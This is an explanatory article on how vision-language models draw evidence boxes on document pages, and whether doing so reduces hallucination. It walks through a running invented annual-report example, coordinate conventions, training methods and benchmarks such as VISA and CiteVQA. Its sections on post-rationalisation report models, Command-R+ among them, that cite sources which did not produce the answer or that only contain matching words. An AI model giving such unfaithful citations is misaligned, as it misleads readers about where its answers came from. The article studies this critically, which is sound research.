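# Bounding-box source grounding in document question answering and its effect on hallucination

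## What is an evidence box, and which errors is it meant to prevent?

Document question answering is the task of answering questions from a set of documents, such as contracts, scientific papers or company reports. Language models can do this, but they sometimes produce an answer, or part of one, that the documents do not support. This error is called an answer hallucination. One proposed remedy is to have the system return an evidence box with its answer. An evidence box is a rectangle on a stated page, with given corner coordinates, that should contain the support for the answer. Software draws the rectangle over the page so that the reader can see where to look.

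Researchers often expect these boxes to do more than save the reader time. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) write in *ViDoRe V3*, a test built on 26,000 pages of professional documents, that trustworthy systems must tie their responses to specific source locations to mitigate hallucinations. But a box does not change the words of an answer, and a system can print a wrong figure and still draw a box beside it. So it matters which errors a box could prevent and which it could at most reveal.

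### One question, from search to box

Suppose an analyst asks how much operating profit the ferry division of Norvane Shipping, an invented company, made in 2024. The answer, £41.2 million, is in a table of results by division on page 112 of the company's 186-page annual report. Page 113 has a table with the same layout for 2023, where the ferry figure is £38.6 million.

The system first searches for documents and gives them to a language model, which then answers the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search can work on page images. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used software that turns the question and each page image into separate lists of numbers, then picks the pages whose lists best match the question's. For the analyst's question, the search might return pages 14, 112 and 113.

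Those images go to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes one such model. A vision encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide and turns each into numbers, and a small network merges neighbouring squares in groups of four. The language model receives the merged squares with the question and writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each merged square also counts as a token, so an A4 page at 150 dots per inch (1,240 by 1,754 pixels) takes up roughly 2,800 tokens. Norvane's whole annual report would take up about half a million. The longest training sequences in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the next model in the series, were 262,144 tokens.

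The other way to fit the pages in is to shrink them, which loses detail. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a very large engineering drawing sent whole within a limit of 2,500 tokens, which shrinks symbols 74 pixels wide to about 13. The small print under a financial table could lose detail in the same way.

If the system works as intended, the model writes that the ferry division made £41.2 million and adds a page number and four coordinates. Other software uses these to draw a rectangle around the table.

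Many systems also use a layout parser, software that divides a page into complete units called elements, such as paragraphs, tables and figures, and gives the coordinates of each. On page 112, a parser might find a heading, two paragraphs, the table and a note. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from VISA's) used a parser to set the correct regions for a test on 711 PDFs, because parsing the same document twice gives nearly identical boundaries. However, the parser outputs every element on the page without indicating which one answers the analyst's question.

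### Coordinates and page numbers

Four numbers define a box by giving the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges, measured from the top left corner of the page. In absolute pixels, the table on page 112 might lie at (124, 526, 1116, 877). Dividing the horizontal values by the page's width and the vertical values by its height, then multiplying by 1000, converts the box to a scale from 0 to 1000. The result is (100, 300, 900, 500), so the table starts a tenth of the way across the page and three tenths of the way down.

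Alibaba's Qwen models have switched between pixel coordinates and a 0–1000 scale. *Qwen-VL* (2023) used the 0–1000 scale. Qwen2.5-VL switched to pixels because, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, relative coordinates fail to represent the real size and position of things. Qwen3-VL returned to 0–1000, which works better with images of varying size and shape and makes the output easier to use (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). If software shrinks page 112 to 724 by 1,024 pixels before it reaches the model, all the pixel coordinates change and someone has to convert them back, while the 0–1000 values stay the same.

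Google's Gemini models also use 0–1000 coordinates but put the vertical coordinate first, according to *LookAnything* (2026). Reading the table's 0–1000 coordinates as pixels on the full-size page produces a box that ends just above the table, while swapping the axes produces a tall strip down the page. In both cases, the model may have found the right evidence.

Page numbers can also cause errors. In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues told models to count pages from 1 and ignore the printed numbers. Loison and colleagues told models to count from 0, and found that Gemini 3 Pro was frequently off by exactly one page, with coordinates that would have fitted the adjacent page. In Norvane's annual report, an error of one page puts the box on the table for the wrong year.

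### What each kind of citation leaves to the reader

A box is the finest of several ways to cite a source.

| What the system cites | In the example | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Norvane's annual report | Find the figure somewhere in 186 pages |
| Page | Page 112 | Find the right table and row on the page |
| Passage | The table's text, copied out | Find that text in the original, with its headings and notes |
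| Region | A rectangle round the table | Read the table and check the row, the year and the unit |

In *VISA*, Ma and colleagues argue for marking evidence with a bounding box. A reader given only a document's name may struggle to find the evidence in a dense file. Citing a passage narrows the search, but matching extracted text to its place in the original takes extra engineering, and highlighting it there requires control over how the document is displayed, which PDFs do not always allow. Charts and images are also hard to turn into passages.

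Written references can point to pages or tables that don't exist. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of errors in scholarly question answering, records a system that cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and a table 19 where there were only four tables. Readers spot these errors at once, but a box on a real page always encloses something, even if only blank paper, so a wrong box can look correct until someone reads its contents.

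Region citation came late to document question answering. DocVQA, a widely used 2021 test with questions about single scanned pages, scored only the answers. Some later collections included boxes. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) mentions VisualMRC, which marked regions on screenshots of web pages, and DUDE, which had boxes only for answers copied straight from the text. Meanwhile, researchers working on text-only systems had turned to citations, which the ALCE benchmark scored automatically in 2023. VISA combined the two lines of research in late 2024, with a vision-language model that answers from retrieved pages and draws the box itself. More tests of region citation followed in 2026, including ViDoRe V3, CiteVQA and DocAttriBench.

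### The task, stated exactly

In *VISA*, by Ma and colleagues, the system receives a question *q* and must find candidate documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ. It returns an answer *a*, the identifier of the most relevant document, and one box on that document, given by its top left and bottom right corners [(*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂)].

One box is often too few. Had the analyst asked how much ferry profit grew from 2023 to 2024, the support would lie in two tables on two pages. A more general form of the task is therefore:

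- Input: a question *q* and candidate pages *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ.
- Output: an answer *a* and one or more pairs (*k*, *b*), where *k* is a page number and *b* = (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) is a box on that page.

The CiteVQA questions need 2.57 elements of evidence on average. Where several documents are in play, each box also carries a document number.

Researchers disagree about how much a box should enclose. In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues require each box to enclose a complete element, so a table is boxed whole, never as a single row, and any caption gets its own box. *VisProve* (2026), a test on scientific papers, requires the minimum sufficient evidence, which means complete sentences in running text but only the necessary part of a table. For the analyst's question, the *CiteVQA* rule requires the full table, while the *VisProve* rule might require only the ferry row with its column heading.

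If the search misses page 112 altogether, the right output is no answer and no box. The VISA team removed the relevant document from a fifth of their training examples and trained the model to write "No answer" in those cases. The *VisProve* instructions, by contrast, forbid an empty list of evidence. A product that followed such a rule would draw a box even when nothing on the pages supported an answer.

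### Two ways to train for it

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of a task with correct outputs and adjust the model to give those outputs a higher probability, token by token. VISA trained its models this way, with the box coordinates as part of the text to predict. In this basic form, the method does not measure distance on the page, so a wrong digit is treated as a wrong token whether it moves the box slightly or by half a page.

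In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, samples several outputs for the same question and compares each score with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a second network trained to estimate the expected score. Suppose the rule gives half a point for the right answer and half for the right box, and four samples score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The standard form, set out in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracts the average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.35. The samples then count +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first more probable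 and the last less probable. If all four had scored the same, the question would have contributed nothing to training. *Look as You Think* (2025) applied GRPO to evidence boxes, with rewards for the separate steps of the model's reasoning.

One of the two middle samples in that example might have the right answer with the wrong box, and the other the wrong answer with the right box. The scoring rule treats them alike, but readers should distinguish between these two errors.

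### Four outcomes for the reader

In the best case, the system returns £41.2 million and a box around the 2024 table. The analyst finds the figure in the ferry row and accepts the answer.

Suppose instead that it returns £41.2 million with a box round the 2023 table. This is an attribution hallucination, a correct answer with a citation to a region that does not support it. An analyst who checks the box finds £38.6 million and may reject the correct answer, while one who doesn't check copies a false reference into the next document. *CiteVQA* (Ma et al.) reports a similar real case, in which the question asked for the hourly rates of two roles during the five optional extension years of a contract. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but cited a different pricing table, which had $145 where the answer had $170. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same rates and cited the correct table. A test that scored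 only answers would have rated the two responses equal. The paper also notes that a model may guess from background knowledge. If Norvane were a famous company, the model might give the right profit figure without using the page.

An evidence box doesn't prevent a wrong answer, but it can help a reader who checks it catch the mistake quickly. For example, the system might return £38.6 million and mark the 2024 table, where the ferry row reads £41.2 million. This can happen because a system can find the right table and still misread it. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test with 15,000 human-written questions on long PDFs, the best model reached only 81.7% accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct pages. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) found something similar in text-only systems in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. An answer could be wrong even when it was drawn from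 the right source, whether that was the supplied text or the model's memory.

The worst case is a wrong answer with a box that seems to support it. Suppose the system returns £38.6 million and draws a tight box around the ferry row of the 2023 table. The box contains the word "Ferries" and the figure 38.6, but not the year, which is in the heading row. An analyst who checks only the marked region will become more confident in a wrong number. A tight box is quicker to read, but it can cut off the year, unit or footnote that would have revealed the error, so the whole-table rule seems safer here. Loison and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 Pro tends to mark single table cells or lines of text, while Qwen3-VL draws larger boxes around whole sections or paragraphs.

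Even a correctly cited source can be false. Suppose Norvane's accountants charged some ferry costs to the wrong division, and the true profit was £36 million. The system returns £41.2 million and marks the right table. This is not a hallucination, because the document supports the answer, but the analyst still has the wrong number. Nothing on page 112 would reveal the error, so the analyst would have to wait for the correction in next year's accounts.

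## Why might pointing to the source make answers more reliable?

Loison and colleagues cite two papers, ALCE and VISA, to support their claim that systems must point to specific locations to reduce hallucinations. ALCE measured how fluent and correct language models' text answers were, and how well the cited passages supported them. VISA measured how often a trained vision-language model answered correctly and how often its box matched the correct region. Neither was designed to test whether a system hallucinates less when it has to point to its source.

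ViDoRe V3 doesn't test this either. Loison and colleagues asked two models to include bounding boxes in their answers and compared the boxes with ones people had drawn, but they did not compare answers with and without boxes. They say boxes are desirable because users can verify the answer. That is a more modest claim, because letting users verify answers doesn't mean the system makes fewer mistakes.

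Pointing to the source could reduce errors in at least four ways, each of which needs separate evidence. Training on boxes could make the model more accurate, the model could locate the relevant part of the document before answering, the system could filter out unsupported answers, and readers could check answers against the source.

### Generating fewer errors

Training on boxes might improve how a model reads a page. Suppose developers train a model on examples like the analyst's question about Norvane, with both the answer (£41.2 million) and the coordinates of the table on page 112. To predict the coordinates, the model has to work out where the ferry figure is. If it uses the same internal computation to produce the figure, learning to locate figures better should also improve its answers, even when nobody asks for a box. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model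 on the same questions and answers, adding boxes to only one copy's examples, and then asking both for answers alone. If the explanation is right, the copy trained with boxes should make fewer errors.

It is doubtful that answering and locating share much computation, since a model could learn them as two largely separate skills. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that vision-language models often direct their attention (the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the output) to the right region and still answer wrongly. Teaching such a model where to look would not fix those mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, had six open models quote their evidence instead of writing coordinates, and used other software to find the quoted regions. The systems found far more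 of the right regions, but answer quality hardly changed. The comparison involved no training, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from training on boxes.

Pointing to the source may also help when the system picks a region first and then answers from it, because there is less irrelevant material to draw on by mistake. If it picks the 2024 table, it should be less likely to copy a number from the 2023 one. If this explanation is right, the same model should make fewer errors when it gives its evidence before the answer than after it. The answer should also depend on the region, so if researchers swapped in the 2023 table, the answer should move towards £38.6 million.

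Software can enforce this dependence. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (2025) divides a page into a grid of 25 or 50 cells, has the model name the relevant ones, then blacks out the rest of the page and asks the same model again. On a 25-cell grid, Norvane's 2024 table would touch ten cells. If the model named only the cells with the ferry row, the heading with the year might be blacked out. If it named the wrong cells, the evidence would be gone and the model would have to guess or decline to answer.

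Showing a model only the correct region of a page seems to do little harm. De Grandis and colleagues masked everything outside that region and measured the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to the correct answer. The average log-likelihood per token rose by 0.061, a relative increase of about 6% in per-token probability. But the dataset supplied the regions, and a model choosing its own would sometimes choose the wrong one.

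Results from Loison and colleagues give a rough idea of how much locating the right pages could improve answers. They classed a question as hard if none of six language models could answer it without the documents. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54.5% of the hard questions correctly from page images found by a search, and 64.7% when given the pages that human annotators had marked as relevant. Some of that ten-point gain must come from pages the search had missed, which pointing could not recover. Even with the right pages, the model got more than a third of the hard questions wrong.

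In a looser version, the model writes the coordinates first but still has the whole page as input, so nothing forces the answer to come from the box. *CofactGVR*, a training method for models that generate evidence before answering, claims that existing methods are prone to shortcuts. It alters the region the model has picked, leaves the question and the original image unchanged, and bases part of the reward on the difference this makes. *DeFacto* (2025) trains models to answer "Unknown" when the relevant region is masked. It also includes examples with random masks, presumably so that the model doesn't learn to answer "Unknown" whenever it sees a mask. Both methods try to make the answer depend on the evidence region, which might not happen without such training.

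Giving reasons first can even make answers less reliable. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) showed models 9,990 photographs from the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. They counted how often a model that had correctly accepted the true statement went on to accept a false one. This rate often rose when models had to reason before deciding, especially in Arabic, and generally fell when they decided first and then justified the decision. The study used photographs rather than documents, and the models didn't draw boxes, but it would be unwise to assume that giving evidence first is safer for documents.

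### Letting fewer errors through

Filtering withholds some of the model's answers without changing any of them. The system produces an answer and a region, a checker decides whether the region supports the answer, and the user sees only the answers that pass. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes the goal as answering as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate within a limit the user sets.

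Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A filter that uses the boxes withholds 14 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. The user sees 70 answers, of which six are wrong, so the visible error rate falls from 20% to about 9%. The model has still made 20 errors, and the user has lost 16 good answers. To show that the boxes helped, researchers would have to compare this filter with one that ignores boxes and also withholds 30 answers, because an ordinary confidence score might do just as well.

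A filter also works only if correct answers come with correct regions. Liu and colleagues tested six models and found that when the models wrote coordinates, between 82% and 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence, so a strict filter would have withheld most of them.

Boxes may help readers catch wrong answers, but only if readers look at the box, read its contents, compare them with the answer, notice any mismatch and act on it. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers, with boxes for only one group. If boxes help, that group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It could instead accept more wrong answers if people treat the mere presence of a box as proof.

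### What the order of writing rules out

Language models write from left to right, and each token depends only on the input and on the tokens already written. If a model writes the answer *a* before the box *b*, the probability of the whole output, given the question *q*, the pages *D* and the instructions *c*, is:

*p*(*a*, *b* | *q*, *D*, *c*) = *p*(*a* | *q*, *D*, *c*) × *p*(*b* | *a*, *q*, *D*, *c*)

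When a product adds a box after each answer, the box itself can't make that answer more accurate. By the time the model writes the coordinates of the table on page 112, for example, it has already written £41.2 million or £38.6 million.

However, the instruction to cite is part of *c*, and the model receives it before writing anything. The instruction might lead the model to rely more on the pages and less on what it remembers from training. It might also make the answers worse, since Liu and colleagues mention earlier findings that strict output formats can hurt language models' performance. Training on boxes changes the model itself, so it can change both factors.

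The order of box and answer is also less clear-cut in practice. In ViDoRe V3, models put boxes inside the answer, so a box after the first sentence comes before the second and could influence it. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may find the relevant table while reasoning, use it for the answer and write its coordinates last, so even a late box can mark a source that shaped the answer. However, readers can't tell from the box alone whether this happened or the model chose the box afterwards to fit the answer.

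### Citing a source that fits the answer

Post-rationalisation means choosing a source to fit an answer reached in another way. This is often possible. In ViDoRe V3, at least one of the six language models could answer 48.6% of the questions without seeing any documents.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in text. It distinguishes between a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, and a faithful one. For a citation to be faithful, the document must also have been among those the model received and have had a causal effect on the claim. In the paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports this. The citation is faithful if the model used the document to answer, but correct and unfaithful if the model answered from memory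 and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart by checking the source.

The experiment assumes that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG, on 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five short passages and wrote an answer with citations. They then took a cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document.

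For example, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon passage along with the two original sources.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document and counted only the cases where the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer:

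| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Cases where the phrase recurred | Planted document cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

The planted documents might have supported the answer. To check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited a planted document and gave it that document alone. It produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% with the sources it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a much larger difference, with the model almost never producing the phrase from the planted documents. They suggest that the model's answers are unstable, that some of the original citations were unfaithful, and that the planted words may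 have acted as hints.

The abstract gives a figure of up to 57% for citations that lack faithfulness. This is the share of planted documents that the model cited, in the condition where this happened most. The experiment didn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Citing the Nixon passage also doesn't show that the model ignored the other two sources, because it may have taken the answer from them and then added every document that contained the name. The experiment does show that the model often cites a document because it contains matching words.

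Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model, now old, in a compressed version and on one set of questions. They did not examine the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that the study is small and that they assumed the extra document did not change how the model answered.

The result is still relevant to locating evidence first, because Command-R+ works in roughly that order. It predicts which documents are relevant and then which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and writes it again with them. But for 522 of the 1,444 questions it cited fewer documents than it had selected, and planted phrases could lead it to cite a document. Selecting sources early evidently doesn't guarantee that the final citations show where the answer came from.

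Evidence boxes may not behave the same way, but a model could make the same mistake with them. Suppose page 14 of Norvane's report says the company spent £41.2 million on new ships. A model that chose its box by matching figures could put it there. The box would contain the right number, but the passage would have nothing to do with ferry profits.

### Hiding part of the page

Researchers can cover a region of a page image and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model presumably needed that region. When De Grandis and colleagues covered the regions in their dataset, the right answer became less probable in 98.8% of examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.9% for InternVL2.5-8B. They had selected those regions by a similar masking test, so the result is partly a product of the selection. It also applies only to the dataset's regions, and a model may cite different ones.

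A harder problem is that documents can repeat the same fact. Norvane's ferry profit might appear in the table, in the chief executive's letter and in a chart. If researchers cover the table, the model can still get the answer from the letter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for 19.5% of the questions they examined on long PDFs, a necessary fact also appeared outside the marked evidence. For financial reports, the share was 54%, in a sample of only 26 questions.

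The researchers then gave four models sets of six pages with parts covered by grey boxes. When they covered the marked evidence but another copy of the fact was present, 76–94% of correct answers stayed correct, compared with only 20–53% when they covered every copy they had found. Covering just one region would often have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the document.

The results are more encouraging for facts without a known copy. When the researchers covered the evidence for these facts, the models still gave only 11–33% of the answers they had previously got right. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest share, but for 14 of its 19 such answers, the fact was still visible somewhere the researchers had missed. So the models did need the page for most facts without a known copy. This doesn't contradict the findings on post-rationalisation, because a model can take its answer from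 the page and still cite the wrong part of it.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that masking can't show which copy of a fact the model used. Covering one region tests whether the model needed that region, and covering every copy tests whether it needed the fact. Changing a number might reveal more. If researchers changed 41.2 to 47.2 in the table but left the letter unchanged, an answer of £47.2 million would suggest that the model used the table. However, the conflict between the two figures might itself affect which one the model uses, so this test would be imperfect too.

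Some developers want to use masking as a filter. EVICT, a 2026 method that Yuan and colleagues discuss, covers the region a model cites, asks the question again and withholds the answer if it hasn't changed, on the reasoning that an unchanged answer can't have depended on the cited evidence. But when Qwen2.5-VL-7B cites the right table, this rule would withhold about 86% of its correct answers if the fact also appears elsewhere, and about 16% if no other copy is known. EVICT's author lists repeated evidence as a weakness and advises against using the test for questions about charts, where most answers that don't change after masking are correct.

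Yuan and colleagues tried to run the test on boxes the model drew itself, but only 18% of the 99 usable boxes overlapped any copy of the fact. Because so many boxes were misplaced, they drew no conclusion about how cited regions affect answers in real systems.

### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

One reply is that readers don't need to know how the model reached its answer. If the box contains the 2024 table and the ferry row shows £41.2 million, the analyst can accept the figure, even if the model recalled it from memory and found the table afterwards. People also look up references for facts they already know. Wallat and colleagues themselves accept that citations make answers easier to verify but can't eliminate hallucinations.

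This reply works for filtering and for checking by readers, since both require only that the region supports the answer. It doesn't help the case for training on boxes or locating the evidence first, because those methods are meant to make the answer itself more accurate, and they can do that only by changing how the model uses the page.

Wallat and colleagues are more worried about readers who can't fully check the source. Legal and medical documents can be hard to interpret, so a reader may trust an answer mainly because it appears to come from a reliable document. That trust is misplaced if the answer came from the model's memory. They suggest that systems should disclose this, for example by listing "model memory" as a source. They also cite research in which explanations increased people's trust even when the explanations were misleading, but note that nobody has yet established whether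 misleading citations have the same effect.

When the answer is wrong, post-rationalisation can also mislead readers who check the source. A model that has settled on £38.6 million and then looks for a match could well mark the 2023 table, which would appear to support the wrong figure. In the Command-R+ experiment, the model cited documents containing planted phrases far more often when it had judged those documents relevant than when they were random. An analyst would immediately notice a citation to a Nixon speech, but could easily accept one to last year's table.

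## How do models learn to write evidence boxes as coordinates?

A vision-language model produces an evidence box the same way it produces an answer, by writing text. Most such models have no separate component for drawing or measuring. To mark the 2024 table, the model has to turn the place where it found the ferry figure into a string of digits. Developers can avoid this step by having the model quote its evidence, but VISA and several later systems train the model to write the coordinates.

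### From a page to twelve digits

Software first resizes the page to suit the model. For Qwen3-VL, it rounds each side to a multiple of 32 pixels, according to *CutVerse* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate media-editing programs. Page 112 of Norvane's report would go from 1,240 by 1,754 pixels to 1,248 by 1,760, giving 39 columns and 55 rows of tokens. The encoder processes the image from top left to bottom right, so each token's place in the sequence corresponds to a place on the page (*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, 2025).

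On the 0–1000 scale, the table lies at (100, 300, 900, 500). Qwen2.5-VL-3B splits a three-digit number into three tokens, as Zhu, Lu and colleagues explain in *Hi-Token* (2026), so the box takes twelve digit tokens plus brackets and commas. For the top edge, the model first writes a 3, which puts the edge between 300 and 399. The next digit, 0, narrows this to 300–309, and the last digit fixes it at 300. On an A4 page, changing the first digit by one moves the edge about 30 mm, the second 3 mm and the third 0.3 mm.

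If the model has already written the answer *a*, and *t*₁, …, *t*₁₂ are the digits of the box *b*, the probability of the box is:

*p*(*b* | *a*, *q*, *D*, *c*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *a*, *q*, *D*, *c*)

The model can't go back to change a digit, so if it starts the top edge's coordinate with a 6, no later digit can move the box up to the table.

Some developers give each of 1,000 positions its own token. *CoME-VL* (2026) describes a model that writes a box as four such tokens between a start marker and an end marker. The output is shorter, but the tokens for 323 and 324 have nothing in common, so the model has to learn each one separately. Zhu and colleagues instead used 60 tokens, one for each combination of axis, decimal place and digit. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B both ways to find described objects in photographs, and compared its boxes with the correct ones by intersection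 over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With the 60 tokens, 31.7% of boxes reached an IoU of 0.95, compared with 23.0% for the 1,000 tokens, or 26.3% after extra tuning.

A high IoU is much harder to achieve for a small region. Suppose the model draws a box of the right size but 10 units too low, about 3 mm on paper. For the 2024 table, which is 200 units tall, the IoU is still 0.90. For the ferry row alone, which is 12 units tall, the IoU is 0.09, and most of the box lies over the row below.

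Token-by-token training does not account for such distances, so Zhu and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on overlap and coordinate error. This improved the rough placement of boxes far more than the accuracy of their edges. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 79.0% to 93.1%, while the share with an IoU of at least 0.95 rose only from 31.7% to 33.4%.

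### Units and small print

Reading a model's coordinates in the wrong format can greatly lower its score. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that InternVL3-38B's boxes had a mean IoU of 0.147 when researchers read the numbers as pixels with a width and height, and 0.829 when they read them as corners on a 0–1000 scale.

Recent models use different conventions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses a scale of 0 to 999, according to *LookAnything*, while OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol sets no firm rule. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave coordinates for a shrunken copy of the image. Anthropic's software had reduced a test image from 1,600 to 1,389 pixels wide, and the answers were accurate to about 2 pixels after the researchers scaled them back up. Gemini 4 mixed units when asked for pixels. Of its answers on 94 whole images, 14 contained coordinates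 above 1000, which can only be pixels, but most of the others were on the 0–1000 scale. When the researchers asked for 0–1000 instead, no coordinate exceeded 1000.

The units can also affect how well a model locates things. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL scored 59.5% when it had to give positions on a 0–999 scale and 20.0% when it had to give them in pixels. When the question gave a pixel position and asked what was there, the score fell by only 3.5 points, so reading coordinates seems much easier than writing them.

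Wrong units don't explain every failure. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) scored the same Qwen3.5 answers on medical images both as pixel coordinates and as coordinates on the 0–1000 scale. The best mean IoU was 0.13, compared with more than 0.7 for models trained on the task.

Small print adds another difficulty. According to Shi and colleagues, Gemini 4 turns every image into about 1,090 tokens, whatever its size. On page 112, each token would cover a square about 53 pixels wide, or roughly two lines of ordinary text. In their tests on symbols, models found fewer targets when each target spanned fewer tokens. Shi and colleagues recommend enlarging images until a target is at least 1.5 tokens wide. By their measure, the figure 41.2 in ten-point type would span less than half a token.

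Models can often read print of this size, so text may need fewer tokens than symbols do. They can sometimes write precise coordinates too. When Shi and colleagues tested models with a single black dot, all but one placed it to within about 2 pixels. The difficulty on document pages may come more from crowding, since a financial table can hold dozens of similar numbers.

### VISA: one answer and one box

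For *VISA*, Ma and colleagues built three datasets of questions and answers with the right box for each:

| Dataset | Pages | Source of the box | Source of the question and answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-VISA | Wikipedia screenshots, up to four pages long | The web page element that contains the long answer in an existing dataset, Natural Questions | People | 87,000 for training, 3,000 for testing |
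| Paper-VISA | Single pages of biomedical papers | An element from PubLayNet, a dataset of page layouts | Qwen2-VL-72B | 100,000 for training, 2,160 for testing |
| FineWeb-VISA | Screenshots of varied web pages | A random passage of more than 50 words | Qwen2-VL-72B | 60,000 for training |

VISA built Paper-VISA and FineWeb-VISA by drawing a red box on the page and asking Qwen2-VL-72B for a question that the box's contents would answer. This method is inexpensive, but another part of the page might answer the question equally well, and a model that boxed that part would be scored as wrong.

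The team trained versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B). At first, each example had one screenshot, which always contained the evidence. The model received the question, the image and its size in pixels, and learned to write the answer followed by the pixel coordinates of the evidence box. The team randomly cropped the screenshots outside the box so that the evidence didn't always appear in the same position.

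The researchers then trained the models on sets of three screenshots, showing the source document and two wrong ones from the top 20 search results. The models now also had to write the number of the source document. In a fifth of cases, the researchers removed the source, and the correct output was "No answer".

A box counted as right if its IoU with the correct box was at least 0.5. An answer counted if it nearly matched the reference, with a difference of at most 20 characters. The table gives the percentages of correct boxes and answers, with equal weight for each type of evidence:

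| Model and input | Wiki-VISA boxes | Wiki-VISA answers | Paper-VISA boxes | Paper-VISA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B without this training, source only | 1.5 | 60.4 | 1.5 | 43.1 |
| Trained 2B model, source only | 37.5 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 38.3 |
| Trained 7B model, source only | 54.2 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 |
| Trained 7B model, source among three documents | 32.3 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 39.2 |

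These figures come from the version published at the 2025 ACL conference. In the December 2024 version, Ma and colleagues reported 37.7% instead of 32.3% for Wiki-VISA boxes with three documents.

The untrained model's 1.5% may be partly due to a mismatch in units. Qwen2-VL's official guideline puts boxes on a 0–1000 scale, according to *Knowledge to Sight* (2025), while VISA's correct boxes are in pixels. Wiki-VISA screenshots are up to 3,920 pixels tall. If the model answered on the 0–1000 scale and nobody converted the numbers, its boxes could never reach below pixel 1,000, roughly the end of the first page. The scores fit this explanation, since the model got 3.4% of boxes right for passages on the first page and 0.1% for passages further down. But VISA doesn't give the units of the untrained model's output, so this is only a guess.

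Another result suggests that writing coordinates was a large part of the problem. Ma and colleagues extracted the text of each element on the Paper-VISA pages and gave it as a list to the language model inside Qwen2-VL-72B. Without further training, the model picked the right element for 43.5% of questions. However, because of errors in the extracted text, it answered only 16.7% of questions correctly, compared with 43.1% from the page image. The test also used PubLayNet's own element boundaries, whereas a real product would depend on a layout parser that makes mistakes.

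After training, the 7B model's accuracy varied with the type and location of the evidence. Given only the source document, it got 75.6% of boxes right for first-page passages on Wiki-VISA, 50.1% for later passages, and 36.8% for tables, lists and other material. The researchers examined 50 of its errors. In 43, the model had marked the wrong part of the document. In four, the box was in roughly the right place but its edges were badly drawn. In the other three, the model had marked a smaller or larger unit than the reference, such as one cell of a table.

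Models also did poorly on page layouts they hadn't been trained on. A 7B model trained on Wikipedia pages got 27.8% of boxes right on scientific papers, and one trained on papers got 0.2% right on Wikipedia. Without random cropping, the Wikipedia model improved slightly on Wikipedia pages, to 58.8%, but fell to 1.7% on papers. Training on all three datasets together gave 58.1% on Wikipedia and 67.6% on papers, so varied training pages seem to help a lot.

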